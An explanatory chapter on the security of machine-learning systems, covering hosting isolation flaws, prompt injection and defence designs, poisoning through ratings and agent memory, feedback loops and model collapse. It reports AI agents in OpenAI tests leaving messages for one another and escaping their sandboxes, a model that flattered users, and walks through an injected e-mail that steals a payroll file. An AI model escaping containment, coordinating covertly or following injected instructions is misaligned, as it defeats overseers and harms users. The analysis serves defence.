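Many companies pay a hosting service to run their models. In 2024 Wiz examined two services that ran many customers' models on shared machines. Both let customers upload their own models, and some model formats, such as pickle, can run code when loaded. The services were in effect running customers' programs, and only the barriers between customers kept one customer's program from reaching another's data.

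The first was Hugging Face, which let people try out an uploaded model through its website. Wiz altered a file containing the language model GPT-2 so that it would run Wiz's commands. Hugging Face's scanners looked for such files, but the site ran even models they had marked as dangerous, because many users still relied on the pickle file format.

The commands ran inside a container, which isolates software from other software on the same machine. The machine was part of a cluster, a group of machines managed together. From the container, Wiz could reach a cloud service meant for the machine and get the machine's credentials. With those credentials, Wiz could list the other containers in the cluster and read stored secrets, which an attacker could have used to reach other customers' models. Wiz described this access to the credentials as a common misconfiguration or insecure default on Amazon's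 service and recommended a setting that blocks it.

Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications in a service called Spaces. Spaces isolated the running applications well, so Wiz put its commands in the instructions for building an application instead. The build machine stored finished applications in an internal registry that many customers shared. Anyone running commands on that machine could read or overwrite every application in the registry, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with malicious versions. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

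Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems. It also adopted vulnerability scanning and Wiz's product for monitoring cloud settings, so Wiz had a commercial interest in its account of the problems.

The second host, Replicate, had better barriers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a container with no credentials for the cluster and no easy way to take over the machine. But the container shared its network connections with a neighbouring one, which Wiz could see exchanging unencrypted messages with a central queue that held many customers' requests. Wiz never found the queue's password, so it injected its own commands into the connection that the neighbouring container had already opened.

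Wiz chose a request from its own second account to avoid touching a real customer's data. It took the request off the queue, changed the address that would receive the result, and put the request back. Wiz's server then received both the prompt and the answer, and could alter the answer. Wiz reported the flaw to Replicate in January 2024, and Replicate promptly introduced new protections, which Wiz doesn't describe. Encrypting the traffic would have stopped this attack. A separate queue for each customer would have limited the harm from any attack that got past the encryption.

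In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion through its handling of datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses and run code on a machine that processed uploads. The attacker then took control of the machine, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. Wiz had found a similar pattern two years earlier, with a model instead of a dataset.

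The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had been running them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to test how well they could exploit software. The sandboxes fetched software packages from a shared internal server that could reach the internet, and many used the same login for it. AI agents in separate tests left messages for one another on the server and then used it to get out of their sandboxes.

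OpenAI's first repair addressed the bugs but not the design flaw. On July 5 and 6, after an outage, the company removed the shared login from new tests and blocked the weakness it had found in the server. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through the same kind of server by a different route.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames a classic failure of isolation, since every agent could reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Nobody could have listed those vulnerabilities in advance, but a weakness analysis would have shown that the agents could get out if the package server failed. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI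 said it was creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access.

### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read, arises from how programs send text to language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of an agent, a model that can use tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. The program keeps a record of the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned. Before each step, it gives the model the whole record as one piece of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has learned only from examples to give some parts more authority than others.

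This is why changing one line of code doesn't remove the problem. The mushroom site's programmer could pass a file name to the shell as data that the shell would never interpret, but a language model has no equivalent setting, because it has to interpret an e-mail to summarise it.

nccdavid proposes that designers treat language models as "potential threat actors" and deny them anything they would deny an attacker, especially when the models handle untrusted text. In a review, this means drawing the trust boundary on the other side of the model. A model that reads strangers' mail belongs with the strangers, and the reviewer can go through its permissions asking whether the company would give each one to whoever wrote the mail.

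The rule, taken literally, would forbid any assistant from reading a private mailbox that strangers can write to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a more workable version, which lets an agent keep powers that an attacker shouldn't have as long as the untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action.

### An e-mail assistant

Suppose the company with the spam filter also offers its customers an assistant that can read their mail, open their private files and send messages. A stranger e-mails a customer who owns a bakery. The message looks like a question about wedding cakes, but it also contains an instruction to find the payroll file and send it to the stranger. The baker then asks the assistant to summarize her new mail.

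1. The assistant reads the stranger's e-mail.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction.
3. The assistant opens the payroll file.
4. The assistant sends the file to the stranger.

Each permission seems reasonable on its own. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The company can prevent the attack by removing one of the three or by separating the steps.

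| Change | Does it stop the theft? | What the baker loses | What the stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access to files | Yes, at step 3 | Help with anything in her files | Steal the contents of other e-mails |
| Let the assistant write drafts but not send them | Yes, unless she sends a draft without reading it | Automatic replies | Put false statements in a draft |
| Allow sending only to people she names in her request | Yes, at step 4 | Replies to people she hasn't named | Alter messages to the people she has named |
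| Ask her to approve every message | Only if she reads each one carefully | Time | Hope that she is tired |
| Have a second model, with no tools, read the mail | Yes, because step 2 no longer leads to step 3 | Tasks in which an e-mail decides what happens next | Make the summary false |
| Fix the list of actions before the assistant reads any mail | Yes, because a summary requires neither opening files nor sending mail | The same tasks | Make the summary false |

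Two of these changes are easy to get wrong. Preventing the assistant from sending messages isn't enough if it can still display images from the web. An image's address can contain text, so a hidden instruction might make the model put payroll figures in an address on the stranger's server. The baker's mail program would then send the figures to that server when it tried to load the image. The second model doesn't protect the baker either if its summary goes back to the first model, because the summary may repeat the hidden instruction. The program has to show the summary directly to the baker.

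Fixing the actions in advance works only for some requests. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. If $D$ is the set of possible mailboxes and $T(d)$ is the set of sequences that complete the task for mailbox $d$, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} T(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

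The request "Send today's schedule to my manager" can meet this condition, because the program can copy the schedule into the message without the model reading it. But "Reply to everyone who asked for an invoice" can't, because the recipients depend on what people wrote. Much of what people want from an assistant is like the second request.

Vendors don't always agree that they should add a missing control. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. In one mode, an application runs a command from its settings to start a tool on the user's computer. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that the command ran even if it didn't start a working tool, and that several products let attackers influence the settings, in some cases through prompt injection. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to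 change the protocol. It was partly right, because starting a local program means running a command, and the products should have protected their settings. But leaving the check to each product means every developer has to know about the danger, as every administrator did with Ray.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs that deliberately limit what an agent can do. In the most restrictive, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A customer service chatbot built this way might send a customer a link to their last order or to the password page. Hidden text in the order can't influence the chatbot, because the chatbot never receives that text.

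A second design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, as in the last row of the table. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to her manager, a malicious calendar entry can change the body of the message but can't add a recipient.

A program that processes many documents can give each one to a separate model with no tools. If the task is to find this month's invoices, each model answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system classifies any other file.

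Willison's "dual LLM" design allows more. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. When it needs an address from an e-mail, for example, it calls a quarantined model to find it. An ordinary program stores the address under a name such as `VAR1`, which the privileged model uses instead. The program fills in the real address only when it sends the message. A fifth design goes further by having the model write a complete program for the task before any untrusted text comes in.

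The last design protects against attacks by the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, labels data instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another can list who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all the data was trusted, and only people allowed to read all of it may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before any important action, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. This check stops the assistant from sending mail to an outside address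 once the stranger's e-mail is in the model's input.

A single untrusted e-mail would soon stop such an agent from doing anything useful, so FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables, much as the dual design does. If the agent needs information from a variable, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed form, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves very little room for hidden instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark. With the policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it was open to attack, like every other agent in the test, and its usefulness was 6.3% lower than the basic agent's because handling variables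 made the work more complicated. The 6.3% leaves out tasks that the policies would block, so a company with strict policies should expect to lose more.

Separation doesn't prevent every leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems for controlling information flow tolerate small leaks and that many relax their own guarantees to remain usable. It advises reviewers to examine those exceptions. For example, a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model can't contain an instruction, but if the answer decides whether the company pays a bill, a stranger who controls the answer also controls the payment.

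It is also hard to define what a secure agent should do, because users often want strangers' e-mails to have some effect. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The standard is then what the agent would have done without an injection, so nobody has to write a separate policy on what it may release. But if the plan itself sends too much to a stranger, the imaginary agent will too, so the comparison won't reveal the problem.

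*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a looser approach that lets agents process untrusted data and blocks only particular dangerous actions. Agents can do more for users this way, but designers have to identify the dangerous actions correctly.

### Can better models and filters do the job?

Some developers prefer to keep agents general and make the models more resistant to attack. They can train a model to ignore instructions that appear in text it should treat only as data, mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it, or use a second model to detect attacks. These methods don't require designers to decide in advance what the agent may do.

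Their results have improved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it operated a web browser with new safeguards, even though the simulated attacker adapted its methods. After the 2026 incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on its models' tendency to attack computers outside their task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. In the runs OpenAI checked, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The experiments tested what the models did without a stranger's instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

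Results against known attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, was among the defences tested.

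Filters also block honest users. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) mentions NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. Researchers use it to measure how often a filter wrongly flags harmless prompts. A stricter filter would stop more attacks on the baker's assistant, but it would probably also block more honest questions about her files.

StruQ, a training method, comes closer to fixing the design. It puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes this as a strong idea but points out that it requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which a company renting a closed model may be unable to do. The separation still depends on what the model has learned.

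Even a 1% success rate can be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 e-mails would work is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack may resist most others, and an attacker who finds a version that works can send it to every customer. The baker might accept that risk if the assistant only sorts her mail, since the worst result is a message in the wrong folder. If the assistant can open the payroll file and write to strangers, the company should first separate the steps, then use the filter to catch some of the remaining problems, such as false summaries.

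## What goes wrong when a system's outputs return as its inputs?

A feedback loop is a path by which a system's outputs influence its later inputs or training data. It can slowly degrade those inputs even when every component of the system passes a review. Suppose the mushroom site mistakes a deadly webcap for a chanterelle. The visitor believes the answer and adds her photograph to the public collection with that label. The next month the site downloads the collection, trains on the photograph and becomes a little more likely to repeat the mistake.

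A reviewer who examined each component separately would find little wrong. The results page shows the model's answer, the download program fetches what the collection contains, and the training program fits the labels it receives. The feedback loop passes through a visitor, so the data-flow diagram may not show it. Each cycle also takes a month, so testing a single version of the model wouldn't reveal the loop.

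McGraw and colleagues list this feedback loop as three separate risks, `raw:8:looping`, `input:4:looped input` and `output:7:looped output`. The output entry mostly refers back to the input entry, and only the raw data entry includes a control. None of their ten system-wide risks is a feedback loop, although a loop does not belong to any single component. Their example is Google Translate, which supposedly trained on web pages that it had translated itself. They call this a rumour when describing the risk but state it as fact when describing the control, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it.

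To find loops, a reviewer can start with each output and ask who sees it, what they might do differently as a result, and whether that changes any data the system will read later. For example, if the spam filter wrongly sends a message to the spam folder, a customer who never looks there won't click "not spam" to correct it.

### Loops that need no attacker

Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Officers discover crime only where they go, so each decision affects the records used to make the next one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this loop as an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

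An urn holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each morning the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of the police to match its share of the crime.

The assumptions are generous to the police. The officer discovers crime at its true rate, with no prejudice about where to look. The program stores only the number of incidents in each place, and the simplest version leaves out crimes that residents report.

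Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. When the police add a ball, the probability that it is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose the chance is 10% in A and 11% in B. B should then get 11/21, or 52.4%, of the police. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, B's share of the first new balls matches that figure. But adding those balls makes the program send the officer to B more often. Once 60% of the balls are black, B gets 62.3% of the new ones. Its share keeps growing, and in the long run the program sends the officer only to B.

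If the two crime rates are equal, the share of each colour in the urn settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. The program's estimates can therefore settle on a large difference between two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate, and collecting more records won't correct it.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two districts of Oakland, using past police records to set the starting balls and estimates of drug use to set the crime rates. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the police, but the urn model sent all of them there. Adding residents' reports, with the same weight as officers' discoveries, greatly reduced the error but did not remove it. The model's equations imply that the busier district's share would then settle at about 60%.

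Their correction is to throw some records away. When an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and keep the record only if its colour differs from the first. If they visit A 90% of the time, they discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The chances of adding a red or a black ball are then

$$p_A\lambda_A p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_B\lambda_B p_A,$$

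where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances of visiting each neighbourhood. Both contain $p_A p_B$, so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. The price is a lot of data. With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the police would keep only 18% of their records. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from places they visit often.

The correction changes only the program's inputs, so it can work on software that the police can't modify. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used at the time, the correction kept predictions around the correct share, though they were still noisy. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs.

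This all depends on officers finding crime at its true rate. If they search people more often in one neighbourhood than in another, they will find more crime there even when they visit both equally, and discarding records won't help. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail in that case. Their results come from simulations, so they show how such a loop can arise but not how much harm it did in any city.

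OpenAI had a similar problem with ratings in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and thought this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Users were probably rating the answers honestly, but people often like answers that agree with them, so the ratings measured the wrong thing. Reweighting the ratings to correct for who had seen which answer would not have fixed this.

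### Loops that an attacker steers

An attacker can exploit a feedback loop most directly in an online system, which keeps learning while in use. Such a system is exposed for longer than a frozen model because anyone who can use it may also be able to influence what it learns. An attacker can also shift its behavior in small steps, none of which looks unusual compared with the previous day's behavior.

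The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. But some of the worst messages appeared after users told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft never published enough detail to separate learned messages from repeated ones. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of poisoning through online learning than people often assume. Either way, the design was flawed because strangers could choose what Microsoft's account said in public and nothing checked the words first.

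Modern chatbots usually don't change their parameters during a conversation. Their makers may, however, collect ratings and use them in a later round of training. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how one user could exploit this:

1. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two answers, one true and one false.
2. If the false answer appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. If the true one appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-down.
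3. The developer trains the model to produce more of what users liked.
4. The model becomes more likely to give the false answer to other people, who never saw the attacker's prompt.

The team used this method to add invented facts, make models write insecure code and spread fake financial news. A filter for suspicious outside text may miss the attack because the model wrote both answers itself. The method works only if a developer trains on ratings from the public without much checking, and the companies that run large chatbots say little about how they select ratings.

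The number of ratings an attacker needs to corrupt depends on the training method and the goal. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a backdoor, a phrase that would make a model obey any harmful request. Corrupting 0.5% of the ratings was enough to mislead the separate model that learns to predict people's preferences, but they had to corrupt about 5% for the backdoor to survive the whole training process. That would be hard in a dataset of millions of ratings, but in one of 20,000 it is only 1,000 ratings.

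An agent that saves notes or past tasks and looks them up when a similar request arrives can have a feedback loop even if its parameters never change. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents whose users shared one memory. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers. In one test, the attacker's questions led an agent that searched medical records to reason that one patient's data were now under another patient's number. The agent saved this reasoning as a successful example. When someone else asked about the first patient, the agent found the example and looked up the second patient instead.

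More than 95% of attempts put a malicious record into memory, and the attack then succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. These agents began with few legitimate records, so they easily retrieved the malicious ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents that already had legitimate records, and it worked far less often. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable in its first weeks.

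Companies have tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial reasons. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Finding a prompt doesn't prove that it worked, but one that works can, unlike ordinary prompt injection, affect conversations long after the visitor has left the page.

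An agent's memory can also go wrong without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) measured errors in a memory store that the agent itself writes to. In one setting, all but 3.6% of 220 runs ended at one of two extremes, so an average error rate would describe almost none of them. Anyone testing an agent's memory should repeat the test many times and look at the result of each run.

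### Loops that run through the public web

Language models learn from the web, where people also publish what the models write. The Berryville Institute calls this loop recursive pollution and ranks it first on its 2024 list of risks. McGraw told Decipher that it was like the feedback between a guitar and an amplifier. In his interview with Farrow, he called any collection of web text gathered after 2021 "pretty suspect".

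No company can see this whole loop. A developer might keep its own outputs out of its training data and still train on text from a competitor's model, or on an article whose author copied a chatbot's mistake.

Researchers usually study a narrower problem, model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the outputs of earlier models. The simplest case needs only a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw $n$ numbers from one with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the variance measures how spread out the numbers are. Then fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the numbers most probable. Its mean is the average of the numbers, $\bar{x}$, and its variance is

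$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

This tends to be too small, because $\bar{x}$ comes from the same numbers and lies closer to them than $\mu$ does. In fact,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2 - n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2.$$

On average, the first sum on the right is $n\sigma^2$ and the term after it is $\sigma^2$. Dividing the difference by $n$ gives an expected variance of $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$. Now draw $n$ new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is

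$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

With $n = 100$ and $t = 100$, it is about 37% of the original. The numbers cluster more and more tightly, and values that used to appear occasionally stop appearing.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in every run still tends to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves only 75% of the original variance. The average stays constant because a few runs have a very large variance. For $n = 100$, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it.

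The collapse takes roughly $n$ rounds, so it would be very slow with millions of samples. Rare items disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues derive bounds on this loss for a simple model of word frequencies. Under those bounds, a word that appears 1,000 times in a large original text is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, while a word that appears ten times has roughly a 10% to 26% chance of surviving that long.

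Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, looked for the same effect in a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. When they kept none of the original articles, the models became clearly worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a model prompted with a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, the models became only slightly worse.

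Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet usually adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models, starting with children's stories. The models got worse when each one trained only on the previous model's output, but they matched or outperformed the first model when all the earlier data was kept. The extra quantity alone didn't explain this, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

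They also proved a bound for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $c$ be the error of the first model. After $t$ rounds the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = ct, \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64c.$$

After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while keeping them multiplies it by about 1.63. When the data are kept, those from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of the collection when the next model trains on them, so each new batch of noise adds less error than the last.

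These results don't rule out some damage. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment didn't test the loss of human writing. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse when the team kept all the data. The models preserved broad differences between faces but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

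### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, two teams disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said it wasn't, because the error had stopped rising.

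Whether keeping the data prevents model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse even if its error stays bounded, because a model trained on ever more natural data would keep improving. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop such improvement.

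Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, modeled the situation on the web more closely. In their model, each new batch contains both real and generated numbers, and nobody knows which are which. They proved that the fitted normal distribution eventually approaches the true one if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

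The estimate of the mean can still take a very long time to become accurate. It improves at the normal rate while generated data makes up less than half of each batch, and more slowly once that share passes half.

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About $10^{15}$ times |

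In their simulation, a million samples, about 100,000 of them real and the rest generated, gave an estimate of the mean only about as accurate as 100 real samples would. Anyone who could pick out the real samples would get a much more accurate estimate. Turgeman and Tirer found similar patterns in a small image generator, except that when the generated share was large, the pictures eventually stopped improving.

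A normal distribution is much simpler than language, and whether collapse happens depends on the assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data prevents collapse under standard conditions, then constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast without those conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists conditions that earlier studies linked to collapse, including how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes. It also cites a study in which biased selection of samples sped up collapse. Selection on the web could help or hurt, since people may publish a model's best answers or its most sensational ones.

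The evidence makes total collapse unlikely for a developer that keeps its old data and continues to add real data. Models trained on web text from after 2021 have improved greatly, which counts against the strongest reading of McGraw's warning. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much. On the mushroom site, that could mean losing the poisonous species with the fewest photographs.

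The institute's worry that models repeat confident errors is also a separate question, because the theorems are about how close a model is to the distribution of its original data, which contained errors too. A false claim could spread from one model to the next while standard measures of text quality kept improving.

### Controls and their costs

Freezing a model stops users from changing its parameters while it is in service, but the model becomes out of date. A frozen spam filter would soon miss new kinds of spam, so the company would have to train another one. The loop would then return unless the new training data came from outside it. An agent's stored memory can also still change when its parameters are frozen, so the designers would have to make the memory read-only too.

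McGraw and colleagues suggest periodically resetting an online system to a known state. This limits how long an attack can build up, but the system also loses whatever it properly learned since the last reset. More frequent resets give an attacker less time but discard more of this learning. The team running the system also needs a copy it knows is good, and an attacker can start again after each reset. For an agent's memory, the equivalent is to delete notes after a set time unless the user confirms them, which takes the user some effort.

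Marking outputs lets a developer recognise them when they return. The mushroom site could keep a record of every photograph it has identified and set aside any that later appear in the public collection. This requires storage, creates a privacy risk, and misses cropped or edited photographs unless the matching tolerates such changes. A text generator can instead use a watermark, a statistical pattern in its choice of words. Rewriting or translating the text can remove the pattern, and other companies' models may not use one. Tools such as *SynthSentry* (2026) try to detect generated text in collections without labels, but an imperfect detector will also discard some human writing. According to Turgeman and Tirer's results, accepting this loss is most worthwhile when more than half of the new data are generated.

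Limiting each user's influence makes a system harder to steer. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 ratings and accepts at most five from each account. An attacker who wants to supply 1% of them needs 20 accounts instead of one. That is a small obstacle if accounts are free, so the developer may have to check identities, which costs money, reduces privacy, and drives some honest people away. A cap also discards ratings from the most active users, who may know the product best. A developer can also give each user of an agent a separate memory. An attacker then can't influence what the agent tells other users just by asking it questions, but the agent can't use what it learned from one customer to help the next.

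The best way to find out whether these measures are working is to use data from a process that the model's outputs don't influence. The police could send officers to some randomly chosen places, and the mushroom site could use its separate test set of expert photographs. Developers of a language model can keep text collected before chatbots became common, although it contains nothing about later events.

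Data that the model has not influenced are hard to collect because somebody has to act against the model's advice or do without it. Police officers, for example, will spend some days in areas where they find little crime. The mushroom site must keep its experts' photographs out of the public collection, or the next download will put them in the training data.

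## What do design reviews find that code-level testing misses, and the reverse?

Reading the mushroom site's code would not reveal its feedback loop, because the loop runs through a visitor. Code-level testing, which means looking for bugs in source code or a running program, would quickly find that one script pastes file names into a shell command, a detail that a reviewer would not learn from a diagram of the site. A 2023 review of YOLOv7, free software that finds and labels objects in images, is one of the few published reviews of machine learning systems that use both approaches and describe them separately.

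### One system, two teams

YOLOv7 is academic work, but companies use this family of models in robots, vehicles and factories. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7 on its own initiative, as Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) describe in *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*. Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on a threat model and shared the results with the whole firm. Two other consultants then spent two engineer-weeks reviewing the code.

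The first pair of consultants worked mainly from research papers and user documentation. They drew a data-flow diagram and listed eight connections within and between three trust zones: the internet, the network of machines that train and run the model, and the YOLO scripts and settings files. Four of the connections start on the internet, and the pair recorded no authentication for any of them.

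They named six possible attackers:

- a user who submits images to a finished model
- a supplier of software packages
- a supplier of images or video
- someone with access to another machine on the network
- someone with access to the machine that runs the model
- a malicious contributor to YOLO's code

They then wrote 13 scenarios, although the company's blog post counts 12. The attacker tampers with the dataset in six, takes over the machine in three, and takes over the YOLO software in four.

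Several scenarios need no mistake in YOLOv7's code, so a programmer could read all of it without finding the problem. In one, a website that supplies training images lets its domain name expire, and an attacker buys it. In another, someone mislabels the images before YOLOv7's users download them.

The code reviewers used the scenarios to decide what to look for, such as whether a malicious dataset, model or settings file could run code on a victim's machine. They ran scanning tools over the whole codebase but couldn't read all of it closely, so they prioritized functions marked as important in the threat model, such as those that read settings files and download datasets. The download function turned out to run any command in a dataset's settings file.

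This focus left less time for other code. The reviewers didn't check whether the models matched their published descriptions, and they looked only briefly at logging and plotting.

The threat model listed the end user as a possible attacker, but none of the 13 scenarios mentions one. The code reviewers, however, found an attack that an end user could attempt, crashing the program with a malformed image. Neither team reported adversarial examples, the top risk on McGraw and colleagues' 2020 list.

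### Sorting the findings

The code review produced twelve findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. Crighton and colleagues didn't divide them into bugs and flaws, but a reader can do so from their explanations and recommended fixes.

| Finding | Severity | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shell commands built as single strings | High | Bug | Passing each argument separately fixes it |
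| 2. Models saved as pickle files | High | Flaw | Pickle files can run code by design, so the project needs another format |
| 3. Settings file run as code | High | Mixed | One function call causes it, but the best fix is to change how the project describes models |
| 4. Pretrained model containing malicious settings | High | Mixed | It exploits the same call, and the design accepts models from anyone |
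| 5. Unsafe operating system commands | High | Mixed | Some need only a local fix, but one runs whatever download script the user's file names, as its author intended |
| 6. Unencrypted download links | Low | Bug | Changing `http` to `https` fixes it |
| 7. Faulty check for YouTube addresses | Low | Bug | The design includes a check, but the code does it wrongly |
| 8. Downloads from any address | Low | Flaw | The code works as intended, but nothing limits which sites it trusts |
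| 9. Malformed images that cause a crash | Medium | Bug | The code can check for a division by zero |
| 10. Exported model that differs from the original | Medium | Flaw | The chosen export method can't represent this kind of model |
| 11. No automated tests | Informational | Neither | It is a gap in how the team works |
| 12. Wrong image size | Low | Bug | The code corrects the size, then uses the old value |

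Of the 12 findings, five are bugs, three are flaws, three are mixed and one is neither. Only one of the five high-severity findings is purely a bug.

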